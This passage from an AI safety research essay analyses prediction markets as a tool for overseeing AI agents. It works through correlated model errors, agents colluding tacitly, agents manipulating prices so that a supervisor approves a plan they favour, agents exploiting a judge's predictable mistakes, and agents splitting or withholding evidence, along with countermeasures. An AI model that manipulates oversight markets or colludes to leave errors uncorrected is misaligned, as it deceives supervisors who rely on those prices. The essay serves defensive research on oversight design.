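All the models had at most 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. TruthfulQA contains questions about popular misconceptions. The models may all have learned these from the same training text, so correlations could be lower on other subjects.

The betting rule may also have made the market less accurate. Agents reported confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 whether or not they were likely to be right, and staked a share of their bankroll equal to their confidence minus the price. Suppose three agents with 0.95 confidence in answer A bet in turn, raising its price from 0.50 to 0.80. A fourth agent, just as confident in answer B, can buy B at 0.20, so it stakes 75% of its bankroll. This lowers A's price to 0.38, so the one dissenter outweighs the other three. The same effect may help explain why a market with a single honest agent stayed above 50%.

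A better rule might use more of the agents' information, but it wouldn't remove the correlation. When Begin and colleagues had copies of four models answer alone, with no market, the average correlation between copies was still 0.68.

### Evidence from stronger models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models may share more errors partly because they fail mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong answer.

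The closest parallel to the ten-agent market is a panel of nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

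All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli also tried giving more weight to accurate judges, as a market does through bankrolls. This and another standard method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. However, "correct" meant the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

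Forecasts of real events seem to be even more correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. But Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which includes chance. Two perfect forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have a correlation of 1 by this measure. The figure therefore exaggerates how many mistakes better reasoning could have prevented.

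The average correlation between pairs of agents' errors can also hide how often all the agents are wrong together. Suppose each of three agents is wrong half the time, and no two agents' errors are correlated. If the errors are fully independent, all three agents are wrong on one question in eight. But if the third agent is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong on one question in four.

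Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen calculated from the correlations between pairs of models. The answer key could be wrong on some of the 17. On the rest, no vote or market among these models could have picked out the correct answer, because none of them had it.

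### When one model knows the answer

More often, at least one model is right and the others outvote it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

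A market ought to do better than a vote here if the correct model is more confident than the mistaken ones, because it can then stake more. But if the mistaken models are all highly confident in the same wrong answer, as Llama's high confidence on TruthfulQA suggests they might be, each will stake just as much as the correct model, and they will outnumber it.

### Mixing different models

The obvious remedy is to use models that make different mistakes. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM). At that correlation, ten agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters instead of 1.4, and adding more agents could never raise the figure above 2.5. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced correlation almost as much, from 0.60 to 0.44. Market accuracy rose from 70.4%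 to 73.2%, but the margins of error overlapped.

The gain from diversity has an exact form for squared errors. If forecasters give probabilities pᵢ with average p̄, and the outcome y is 0 or 1, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term measures disagreement. Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90 to an event, and it happens. Their average squared error is 0.085, but their average forecast of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0625.

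Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues used this idea in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) to choose the best combination of five forecasts from five models. It had two forecasts from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combination's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the remaining models made similar forecasts. The test had only 113 questions, so these effect sizes are rough.

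Diversity does less to stop models from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims. If both rates are 20%, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 and reducing both rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Even with no correlation, two models with rates of 20% would both accept 4% of false claims.

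Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by about this much. But with one way of reading the models' internal states, shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An operator choosing a second checker would often do better with the more accurate model than the less familiar one.

They also propose a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. The operator asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted. It misses the error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

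Agents can also differ in what they read. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that agents with identical evidence make nearly identical errors, and that dividing the documents among them makes their errors partly independent, so averaging can cancel some of them. To check a program, one agent could read the code while another runs tests. The agents would then have to work out from the price what the others had found, which the AI traders in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* often failed to do.

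### When AI forecasters match professionals

AI systems have become much better forecasters since most of these experiments. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described top humans and AI systems as being in "a statistical dead heat". It cites a Metaculus Cup in which humans took the first two places and an AI came third, though luck plays a large part in these seasonal contests because they have only about fifty questions.

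The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though part of that test gives the AI systems a market price to start from. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they had received, and none clearly did better. Good Judgment, which works with human superforecasters and so has an interest in the question, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices "will move when the market moves".

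Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 access to price histories for 100 Polymarket questions but no web search. They arranged the model in five ways and measured the average squared error of its forecasts. The market price had an error of 0.152, compared with 0.153 for a single chain of three steps, 0.159 for the average of three independent copies, and 0.181 for copies that had to keep revising until they agreed. No arrangement beat the market price, but the sample was too small to establish the ranking.

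A forecaster that relies on the market price is what Grossman and Stiglitz call an uninformed trader. It can be very accurate as long as someone else does the research. An oversight market on a new program has no outside price to copy, so AI traders may do worse there than their results on questions with existing prices suggest.

The Metaculus contests are better evidence of individual skill, but a high average score doesn't show whether the bots fail on the same questions. Suppose ten agents check many claims and each is wrong on 5% of them. If their errors are independent, six or more agents will be wrong together on only about three claims in a million. If they are all wrong on the same 5%, the market will give the wrong answer with high confidence on 50,000 claims in a million. The agents are equally accurate in both cases, so an operator has to compare their errors on individual settled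 questions to tell which case applies.

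## Traders who gain by leaving an error in place

An agent that has found an error and has the credits to correct it may still prefer to leave the price alone. It might expect to resell an overpriced contract, or want to hide how it found the error. It might also have a stake in the decision the supervisor will base on the price. The premise about motive holds only if the agent gains more by correcting the error than by leaving it in place.

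### Riding a bubble

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) explain in *Bubbles and Crashes* why informed traders may hold a share they know is overpriced. In their model, a share price grows faster than the company's value. Traders notice this one after another, and none of them knows how many others have noticed. No single trader is large enough to bring the price down, so the bubble lasts until enough of them have sold or an outside event ends it.

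Each trader weighs another day of growth against the risk of a crash. Let g be the daily growth of the price, r what the money would earn elsewhere, β the share of the price that a crash would wipe out, and h the probability of a crash that day. The trader keeps the share as long as

hβ < g − r

If the price of an asset in a bubble grows one percentage point a day faster than other investments, and a crash would wipe out 30% of that price, a trader will hold the asset while the daily probability of a crash is below 3.3%. Because each trader expects the others to hold too, the bubble can keep growing even after enough traders have noticed it to end it by selling.

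*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) found this pattern among hedge funds, which invested heavily in technology stocks during the boom, then cut their holdings of individual stocks before their prices fell, and so avoided much of the crash. This suggests the funds knew the stocks were overpriced, although a fund that was merely good at following trends might have made similar trades.

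An AI agent that holds event contracts until settlement doesn't need to wait for other traders to agree with it, because their views don't affect its payment. But if the operator pays agents according to the latest price, they again have a motive to ride a bubble. Suppose a "no flaw" contract trades at 0.80 and an agent knows it is worth 0.50, but expects mistaken agents to push it to 0.90 before the next monthly payment. Buying would earn the informed agent 12.5% in a month and push the price further from 0.50.

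### Waiting for another agent's information

Even agents that hold contracts to settlement can gain by waiting. Suppose a program fails only if two components are both faulty. Each is faulty with probability 0.5, and a different agent has tested each one. The contract on failure opens at a price of 0.25 in an LMSR market with b = 100.

The agent that trades first moves the price to 0.50 if its component is faulty and to 0 if it isn't, and expects a profit of 21.6 credits. The other agent can then work out both test results, move the price to 1 or 0, and expect a profit of 34.7 credits. Each agent would therefore rather trade second, whatever its own test result.

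Copies with identical information have the opposite incentive, because the first to trade takes the whole profit. So an operator that divides the evidence among agents to make their errors less correlated may also give them a reason to wait. If the market has a fixed number of turns, the information still arrives by the end, but a supervisor who reads the price earlier will miss it. Closing the market at random discourages waiting. In this example, always waiting beats always trading first only if there is more than a 62% chance that the other agent will trade and that the market will then stay open for another turn. But a market that closes at random can close before anyone has traded.

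### Keeping a method secret

Traders may hold back to protect their future profits. Makarov and Plantin (2012), in *Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage*, doubt that skilled investors as a group are short of money. In their model, traders together have enough capital to exploit every mispricing, but each can exploit only one at a time. A trader who finds a second mispricing could sell the position in one of the two to a colleague with money to spare. But the trader would have to explain the trade, and the colleague could then use the same method to find other mispricings.

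Let x measure how quickly opportunities pay off and y how quickly a trader finds them, both relative to the rate at which traders discount the future. With two opportunities open at any time, a trader who shares the method with one colleague expects to earn the following fraction of what a trader who keeps it secret earns:

(1 + x + y)(1 + 2x + 2y) / ((1 + 2x + y)(1 + x + 2y))

If x and y are both 10, this is 0.90. The two traders together would earn 79% more than one working alone, yet the one who discovered the method would lose 10% by sharing it. A large enough payment from the colleague would make up for that loss, but the colleague has little reason to pay much after hearing the explanation, because it can then look for another opportunity itself.

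Makarov and Plantin find that traders keep their methods secret when opportunities take a moderate amount of time to pay off. A longer wait delays the competition that sharing creates but also intensifies it, because traders run out of open opportunities more often. When opportunities are easier to find, traders keep their methods secret over a wider range of waiting times.

The model implies that traders will share ideas they can use only once. That fits the investors Ljungqvist and Qian studied, who published evidence against particular companies. In an AI market, an agent could publish a flaw that exists in only one program. An agent with a general technique for finding hidden flaws would lose more by sharing it. It could still trade on each flaw without explaining it, so secrecy would make prices less accurate mainly when the agent lacked the credits or time to check every program itself.

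An operator has remedies that a financial market lacks. It can copy the agent, buy the agent's technique for a fixed fee, or clear its memory and bankroll after each question so that the agent has no future profits to protect.

### Releasing evidence in small pieces

Some schemes reward an agent for changing a forecast. *AI safety via market making* traces this idea to Katja Grace's proposal "How to buy a truth from a liar", which rewards a liar whenever its information changes the listener's mind. Paul Christiano concluded that the proposal wouldn't work, because a liar that plans ahead would split its information into ever smaller pieces to collect more rewards.

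If the reward is the distance the forecast moves, as in market making, an agent gains from splitting its argument only when the forecast changes direction. Moving the forecast from 0.70 to 0.40 and then to 0.10 earns 0.60, the same as a single move. In the earlier example of the program with a possible overflow, the three arguments moved the forecast from 0.70 to 0.30, up to 0.75 and down to the judge's 0.10, for a total reward of 1.50. One argument containing all three facts would have earned 0.60.

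Dividing evidence into smaller pieces makes the forecast change direction more often, even if every piece is true and the forecaster interprets it correctly. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.50 and the agent's evidence will eventually settle the question. The agent divides the evidence into many weak test results, each of which moves the forecast up or down by the same amount. The forecaster considers both directions equally likely, since otherwise it would already have changed its forecast. The forecast then moves up and down in these steps until it reaches 0 or 1.

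| Size of each move | Expected number of moves | Total reward for distance | Total reward for distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 25.00 | 0.25 |

An agent can multiply its reward by 50 without lying by splitting the evidence into moves of 0.01, which leaves the forecast wrong for much longer. Hubinger avoids this by requiring a myopic trader. The last column suggests rewarding the square of each move instead. Splitting then gains nothing on average, but only if the forecaster is well calibrated. In the overflow example, the forecaster overreacted to each argument, so the agent would still have earned 0.79 from three arguments, compared with 0.36 from one.

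The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) more reliably removes the motive to leave an error in place. Moving a price in ten steps costs the same as moving it in one, and an agent must pay to push the price the wrong way.

### Learning not to compete

Agents that meet repeatedly may also learn to leave part of an error uncorrected because competing to exploit it lowers profits for all of them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested this in a simulated financial market. In each period, two trading algorithms learn the exact value of a new asset and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders, and other investors ignore news but buy more when the price is low. A market maker sees the total order but not who placed it, and sets one price for everyone.

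The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Their inputs are the current value and the previous period's value and price. They can't communicate and aren't programmed to cooperate.

The benefit of restraint comes from the single price. Suppose each unit ordered moves the price by λ, the asset is worth v, and its average value is v̄. If n informed traders compete, each orders

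(v − v̄)/((n + 1)λ)

A cartel maximising their joint profit would have each order

(v − v̄)/(2nλ)

Multiplying by nλ shows how far their combined orders move the price towards its true value. Two competing traders close two thirds of the gap and nine close 90%, but a cartel of any size closes only half.

In the market with little random trading, the algorithms made, on average, about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made compared with competing traders. By the formulas above, the price moved about 58% of the way to the true value, compared with 67% under competition, so the remaining error was a quarter larger. The algorithms earned only about 10% more than they would have by competing.

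Dou and colleagues then forced one algorithm to place a larger order for a single period. It earned more and its rival lost money. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less, then gradually returned to smaller orders. This resembles a cartel that punishes cheating by starting a price war. When the researchers hid the previous period's price from the algorithms, the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment had sustained it.

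With a lot of random trading, the algorithms still traded cautiously but did not react when one of them broke the pattern. Their caution here came from a flaw in how they learned. If a large order happens to lose a lot of money, the algorithm gives that action a low score and stops trying it, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. If a large order happens to make a lot of money, the algorithm repeats it until the score falls to a realistic level. As a result, only errors caused by bad luck persist, and they affect large orders most. Restricting the algorithms' memory can prevent them from punishing one that breaks the pattern, but it may make this bias worse.

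Both patterns made prices less accurate, and both generally weakened as the number of informed traders rose from two to nine. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. His objection matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but it doesn't change the loss of accuracy.

The experiment took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, far more than any oversight market would have. Language models may need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language models setting prices for competing products quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were. The models in this study were mostly selling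 goods, however, and a seller has no hidden information to reveal through its price.

An LMSR market does not reward agents in a similar way for buying less. The price rises with each contract an agent buys, but the agent still pays the lower prices for the earlier ones. If two agents both know that a contract priced at 0.50 is worth 0.80, they would give up profit by stopping before the price reaches 0.80. The risk that traders will leave an error in place is greater in markets that fill every order at one price.

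The learning flaw could still affect agents in an LMSR market, because large bets lose more when a settlement is unlucky. The operator can correct the flaw during training. Once a question has settled, the cost formula shows what every other trade at that price would have earned, so the developer can train the agent on all those trades instead of only the one it made.

### Traders with a stake in the decision

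Suppose an agent wants the supervisor to approve a research plan, perhaps because a copy of the agent wrote it. The plan has a 0.30 probability of being safe, and the market price matches this. At b = 100, the agent can push the price to 0.80 for 125 credits, with an expected loss of 58.3 credits. The trade is worthwhile if the agent values approval at more than 58.3 credits and nobody corrects the price in time.

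An agent that knows the true probability can also profit from the push. It can push the price back for 98 credits and expect to gain the same 58.3, enough to cover almost two of the 30-credit checks discussed earlier. Without the manipulator, the agent would have earned nothing, because the price was already right.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a formal model of a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know. The average target has no effect on prices, because traders allow for it in advance. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the profits of informed traders. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post summarising the argument, describes manipulators as essentially noise traders and predicts that markets will become more accurate when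 more people with money are known to want to manipulate them.

Field evidence is less encouraging. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users bet with a currency they could donate to charity. For each market, they randomly chose to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone. This created a gap of about 10 points between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down.

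| Time after the bets | Remaining gap, in percentage points | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

In the first week, the gap closed by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the rest. It closed by 47% if the same question also appeared on Metaculus and by 23% if it didn't, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. A follow-up in 110 markets that paid out in dollars gave broadly similar results. The researchers moved each of those prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72.

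### What decides whether manipulation is corrected

Hanson and Oprea's theory assumes that the other traders know a manipulator may be present. Traders in the Manifold experiment had no particular reason to suspect one, so a random bet could look like an informed one. In a simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi, about 40% of the initial price change disappeared when traders kept to their own beliefs, and none of it did when they fully adopted the market price as their belief. An unexpected manipulator would therefore find it especially easy to mislead AI agents that have learned to infer information from prices.

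Warning everyone that manipulators may be present could help traders, but it may also make the price less useful. *Manipulation and Mistrust in Prediction Markets* (2022) reports experiments in which managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on prices and made worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

The size of the push also matters, because correcting a small error earns a trader very little. At b = 100, returning a price from 0.55 to a true value of 0.50 earns an expected 0.5 credits, while returning it from 0.90 earns 51. A trader would pay 30 credits for a check only if it expected errors closer to the larger size. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their small pushes lasted because the resulting prices still looked plausible.

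A small price change can be enough to change a decision. Suppose the supervisor approves any plan priced at 0.95 or above, and the true probability that a plan is safe is 0.93. Moving the price from 0.93 to 0.95 takes a stake of 34 credits but loses only 0.4 on average, and another agent would expect to earn only 0.4 by moving it back. Raising b to 1,000 would increase the stake to 336 credits, more than an agent with 100 could stake, but it would also make honest corrections harder to afford. The supervisor could instead pay for an independent check whenever a price is close to the cut-off.

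Traders also need time to correct a manipulated price. If a manipulator trades just before the supervisor reads the price, other traders can't correct it in time. The operator can make this manipulation harder by reading the price at a random moment or averaging it over a longer period.

Correcting an error also requires honest traders with enough money. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that well-funded manipulators in laboratory markets could stop prices from conveying useful information. AI agents may pose a greater problem because copies of one model could all trade to get the same plan approved, which would push the price in one direction. The argument that manipulation pays for research holds only if someone trades against the manipulators. In experiments by Begin and colleagues, LMSR markets retained some accuracy even when most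 agents were adversarial, but those markets included at least one honest agent.

An agent can manipulate the market without risking a loss if the market cancels bets on plans that the supervisor rejects. An agent that wants to block a safe plan could push the plan's price down until the supervisor rejects it, then get its whole stake back. To make such an agent risk a loss, the market would sometimes have to settle bets on a rejected plan, either by investigating the plan anyway or by carrying it out, which is a bad idea if the plan might be dangerous.

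### When strategic traders still reveal what they know

Ostrovsky's theorem implies that if a contract is separable, meaning that traders can't get stuck agreeing on a wrong value, its price will eventually reflect what the traders collectively know, even if some of them wait or bluff.

Whether a contract is separable depends on how the agents' information combines. For example, if each agent checks one component, a contract that pays 1 only if every component is sound is separable. If one agent finds a fault, it knows the contract is worth 0, so the agents can't all agree on a positive price.

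A contract on whether two modules use different units is not separable if each module is equally likely to use metric or imperial. Two agents that have each read a different module are stuck at 0.50, like the traders in the Iowa example. A second contract, on the first module's units, would end the deadlock, but the operator would have to realise that units matter to add it.

Ostrovsky's other assumptions vary in how easily an AI scheme can meet them.

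| Assumption | In an AI scheme |
|---|---|
| Traders start with the same beliefs | Roughly true of copies of one model, less so of different models |
| A trader can move the price to any value | Possible if bankrolls are large relative to b |
| Trading continues without a fixed last turn | Only approximate; Begin and colleagues allowed three rounds |
| Traders maximise their expected payment | Training may leave them too cautious, as in the experiment by Dou and colleagues |
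| Traders care only about payments from this market | Hard to verify, and false for an agent that wants a plan approved |
| The market pays according to the true value | Possible only if someone eventually learns the answer |

Large bankrolls help meet the second assumption, but they give manipulators more power if the fifth is false. Using copies of one model helps meet the first, but copies that have all read the same code have little information to pool.

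The theorem also covers only one market at a time. Agents that meet again on later questions can reward or punish one another for how they traded on earlier ones. This gives them a reason to leave errors uncorrected that is not in Ostrovsky's model. Even an operator that doesn't know the answer to any question can weaken this incentive by hiding the agents' identities and past trades and by changing which agents meet.

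## Bets settled by a judge's opinion

In period 3 of Shleifer and Vishny's model, everyone learns what the asset is worth. Traders in Ostrovsky's model also receive payments based on the asset's true value once trading ends. In AI oversight, nobody may ever learn whether a long scientific argument was sound, so the operator has to pay traders according to a judge's opinion of it.

When a judge's opinion settles a bet, traders make money by predicting the judge. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of being secure, given everything the traders know. The judge can't follow the argument about its likely flaw and has a 90% chance of calling it secure. A contract that pays on the judge's verdict is worth 0.90. In an LMSR market with b = 100, an agent that moves the price from 0.20 to 0.90 expects to gain 115 credits, and an agent that moves it back expects to lose 115. Giving the traders more capital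 or patience would only bring the price closer to 0.90, and perfect arbitrage would make the price reflect the judge's error in full.

A supervisor can correct the market's prices for the judge's errors if those errors are random. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time, whether or not a program has a flaw. Traders who are certain of a flaw will price "flaw" at 0.80, and traders who are certain there is none will price it at 0.20. Subtracting 0.20 from the price and dividing by 0.60 recovers the traders' own probability of a flaw. But if traders can tell which fifth of the programs the judge will get wrong, every price will be close to 0 or 1, and one in five will be close to the wrong one. No formula can separate the wrong prices from the right ones. AI traders that have studied thousands of the judge's past verdicts may well be able to predict the judge's mistakes.

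### Disputed settlements in real markets

Even a bet on a public event needs someone to declare the result. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. No qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed settling the contract as "yes". Others challenged the proposal, which sent it to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, but the contract still settled as "yes". Traders who had correctly bet on "no" lost their money. The vote is final, so it determines the payout even when it contradicts the facts.

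Traders can also profit by corrupting a final vote. Once the real outcome is clear, contracts on the losing side cost almost nothing, so someone who buys them at 0.02 and then swings the vote multiplies their money by 50. Liu and colleagues propose that voters put up stakes, with the stake needed to control a vote at least as large as the possible gain from corrupting it. Anyone who thinks a vote was wrong can pay a bond to send it to a more trusted reviewer, who can confiscate the stakes of those who voted wrongly. In simulations based on Polymarket's history, rewards of up to about $120 per market attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets the system accepted, under baseline assumptions about the cost of checking. The scheme still depends on a reviewer who can recognise a wrong vote, which is reasonable to assume for a minerals deal but not for an argument that no reviewer can follow.

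Some contracts don't specify which fact should settle them. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether a particular Claude model would be the "top-ranked AI model" on April 30, 2026. The rule didn't name a leaderboard, so traders had to guess how Kalshi would interpret it. On Polymarket, disputed markets represent about $972 million in trading volume, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026).

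### Circular arguments

Hubinger's market-making scheme trains a forecaster, M, to predict a judge's final opinion, and a trader, Adv, to write arguments that change M's prediction. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, whereas the judge of a debate only has to recognise the better of two arguments.

His example is adding a long list of numbers when the judge can add only two at a time. In a debate about 1,024 numbers, one side states the total and the sum of each half. The other side picks the half it thinks is wrong, and the first side splits that half again. After ten splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe what Adv says about either half, so Adv would have to lead the judge through all 1,023 additions.

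Hubinger replied that Adv could cite M's own predictions. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is M's answer for its first half plus M's answer for its second half.

If M gives the wrong total for a list of one number, Adv can earn a reward by pointing to the number. Once M gets those lists right, Adv can correct any mistake about a list of two, then a list of four, and so on. After ten doublings, M immediately gives the correct total for 1,024 numbers, so Adv has nothing left to correct.

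The proof requires the judge to trust M on questions the judge can't check. Shah accepted that this works for sums, because every argument leads to a smaller question until it reaches one the judge can check. Arguments on other subjects may be circular. For example, M's argument for 8 − 5 = 2 might be that 2 + 5 = 8, and its argument for 2 + 5 = 8 might be that 8 − 5 = 2. Each step is valid, but both answers are wrong. With much longer equations, a judge could check each step without noticing that the answers are wrong. A trader looking for contradictions would find none, because the two answers are consistent with each other.

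Hubinger thought a judge could, in theory, insist on arguments that lead to simpler questions whenever the claim is computable. Shah doubted that people could enforce this rule in practice, but thought it plausible that some other argument would usually break the circle, since there are many ways to argue for a true claim.

Hubinger's reply is convincing for questions that have a natural order. Someone inspecting a program can often start with the modules that depend on nothing else. A research plan may have no such starting point. Its author might make two claims, neither simpler than the other: that the plan is safe because a monitoring system would catch any problem, and that the monitoring system is reliable because the models it watches are safe.

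Long chains are error-prone even when they aren't circular. If each of the 1,023 additions has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that M already answers every smaller question perfectly, but a partly trained model does not.

### A trader that shows one coin at a time

Shah also described a case in which nobody lies or argues in circles. Suppose someone has tossed 1,000 coins and 600 landed heads. M and Adv can see every coin, but the judge can look at only one per round. The judge estimates the total number of heads by counting the heads it has seen and adding half the number of coins it hasn't seen. Each head it sees raises the estimate by 0.5, and each tail lowers it by 0.5.

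If a run lasts ten rounds and Adv reveals a random coin in each, the judge will see about six heads and assume that half of the other 990 coins are heads, for a final estimate of about 501. M does best by predicting 501, even though it has access to the correct answer, 600. Each new coin then raises M's prediction by about 0.4 if it is heads or lowers it by about 0.6 if it is tails, so Adv earns something in every round.

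Now suppose Adv can reveal all the coins at once and M has learned to answer 600 from the start. Adv's arguments then change nothing, and its reward is zero. If Adv instead revealed a random coin in some rounds and nothing in others, it would earn more once M had adjusted. Shah concluded that it is not an equilibrium for M to give the true answer immediately.

Hubinger answered that Adv would behave this way only if it accounted for how its habits affect M's predictions, and that a myopic Adv, in his sense, treats those predictions as fixed. Shah replied that the training procedure may not produce a myopic Adv. He thought one could prove that debate training reaches its equilibrium, because one debater's gain is the other's loss, but he guessed that market making would not converge on the truth. Hubinger agreed that the developer would need extra constraints to get this kind of myopia, and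 that nobody yet knew whether the ones he proposed would work.

Myopia removes Adv's incentive to leave the truthful state but gives it no incentive to stay. If M answers 600 whatever Adv writes, Adv earns zero whether it reveals every coin or none, so training would not correct an Adv that gradually stopped revealing coins. The judge would then end at 500, and M would have to learn to predict 500.

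A judge could also do better by assuming that the hidden coins resembled the visible ones. If Adv chose coins at random, this judge's estimate would end near 600 on average. But Adv could instead show ten heads in a row and push the estimate to 1,000. Shah accepted that some rule would solve the coin problem, but doubted that judges would find a suitable rule for every question.

Hubinger's other defences work better against lies. Suppose Adv claims to have picked two of 100 numbers at random and found 20 and 30, which suggests a total of 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest, and the total is about 1,000. In the next round, Adv can question the stored copy that made the claim, show that the sample wasn't random, and earn a reward for the correction. In the coin example, questioning the copy that revealed the coins would expose nothing, because everything it showed the judge was true.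 Counter-arguments don't help in that example either if the run ends after ten coins.

Some questions take longer to think through than a training run allows. An educated person in 1690 could have heard many arguments about whether liberal democracy was a good idea without reaching an opinion that later arguments wouldn't change. If every run stops after a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict such half-formed opinions. Hubinger would prefer to end each run when M's predictions settle, but he said he couldn't predict what M would do with a question that takes people longer to think through than any in its training.

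### The marginal value mechanism

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh tried to reduce the judge's errors by delaying payment until every copy of an AI system has stopped adding information. Under their marginal value mechanism, the payment for useful information described earlier, the judge then estimates how much each copy's information improved the judge's decision. Each copy receives that amount, which can be negative, minus the cost of producing the information.

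They begin with a case that defeats a simpler scheme, which pays for information as soon as the evaluator has read it. An evaluator thinks an event has a probability of 0.10. A true but misleading fact raises this to 0.40, while the fact and its context together raise it only to 0.20. The evaluator's forecast earns the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens. If the seller reveals only the fact, the evaluator believes the new probability is 0.40 and expects an improvement of

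0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31

If the seller adds the context, the expected improvement is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04

The seller therefore expects to earn seven times as much by leaving out the context. The marginal value mechanism changes this incentive, because another copy can add the context before anyone is paid. The same formula gives the rewards in each case, ignoring the cost of producing the information.

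| What the copies reveal | First copy's reward | Second copy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 0.31 | 0 |
| The fact, then the context from a second copy | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| The fact and the context together | 0.04 | 0 |

A first copy that expects to be corrected will reveal both at once. But the second copy will supply the context only if doing so costs less than 0.09. If it costs more, the first copy can keep its 0.31, and the evaluator's estimate will stay at 0.40.

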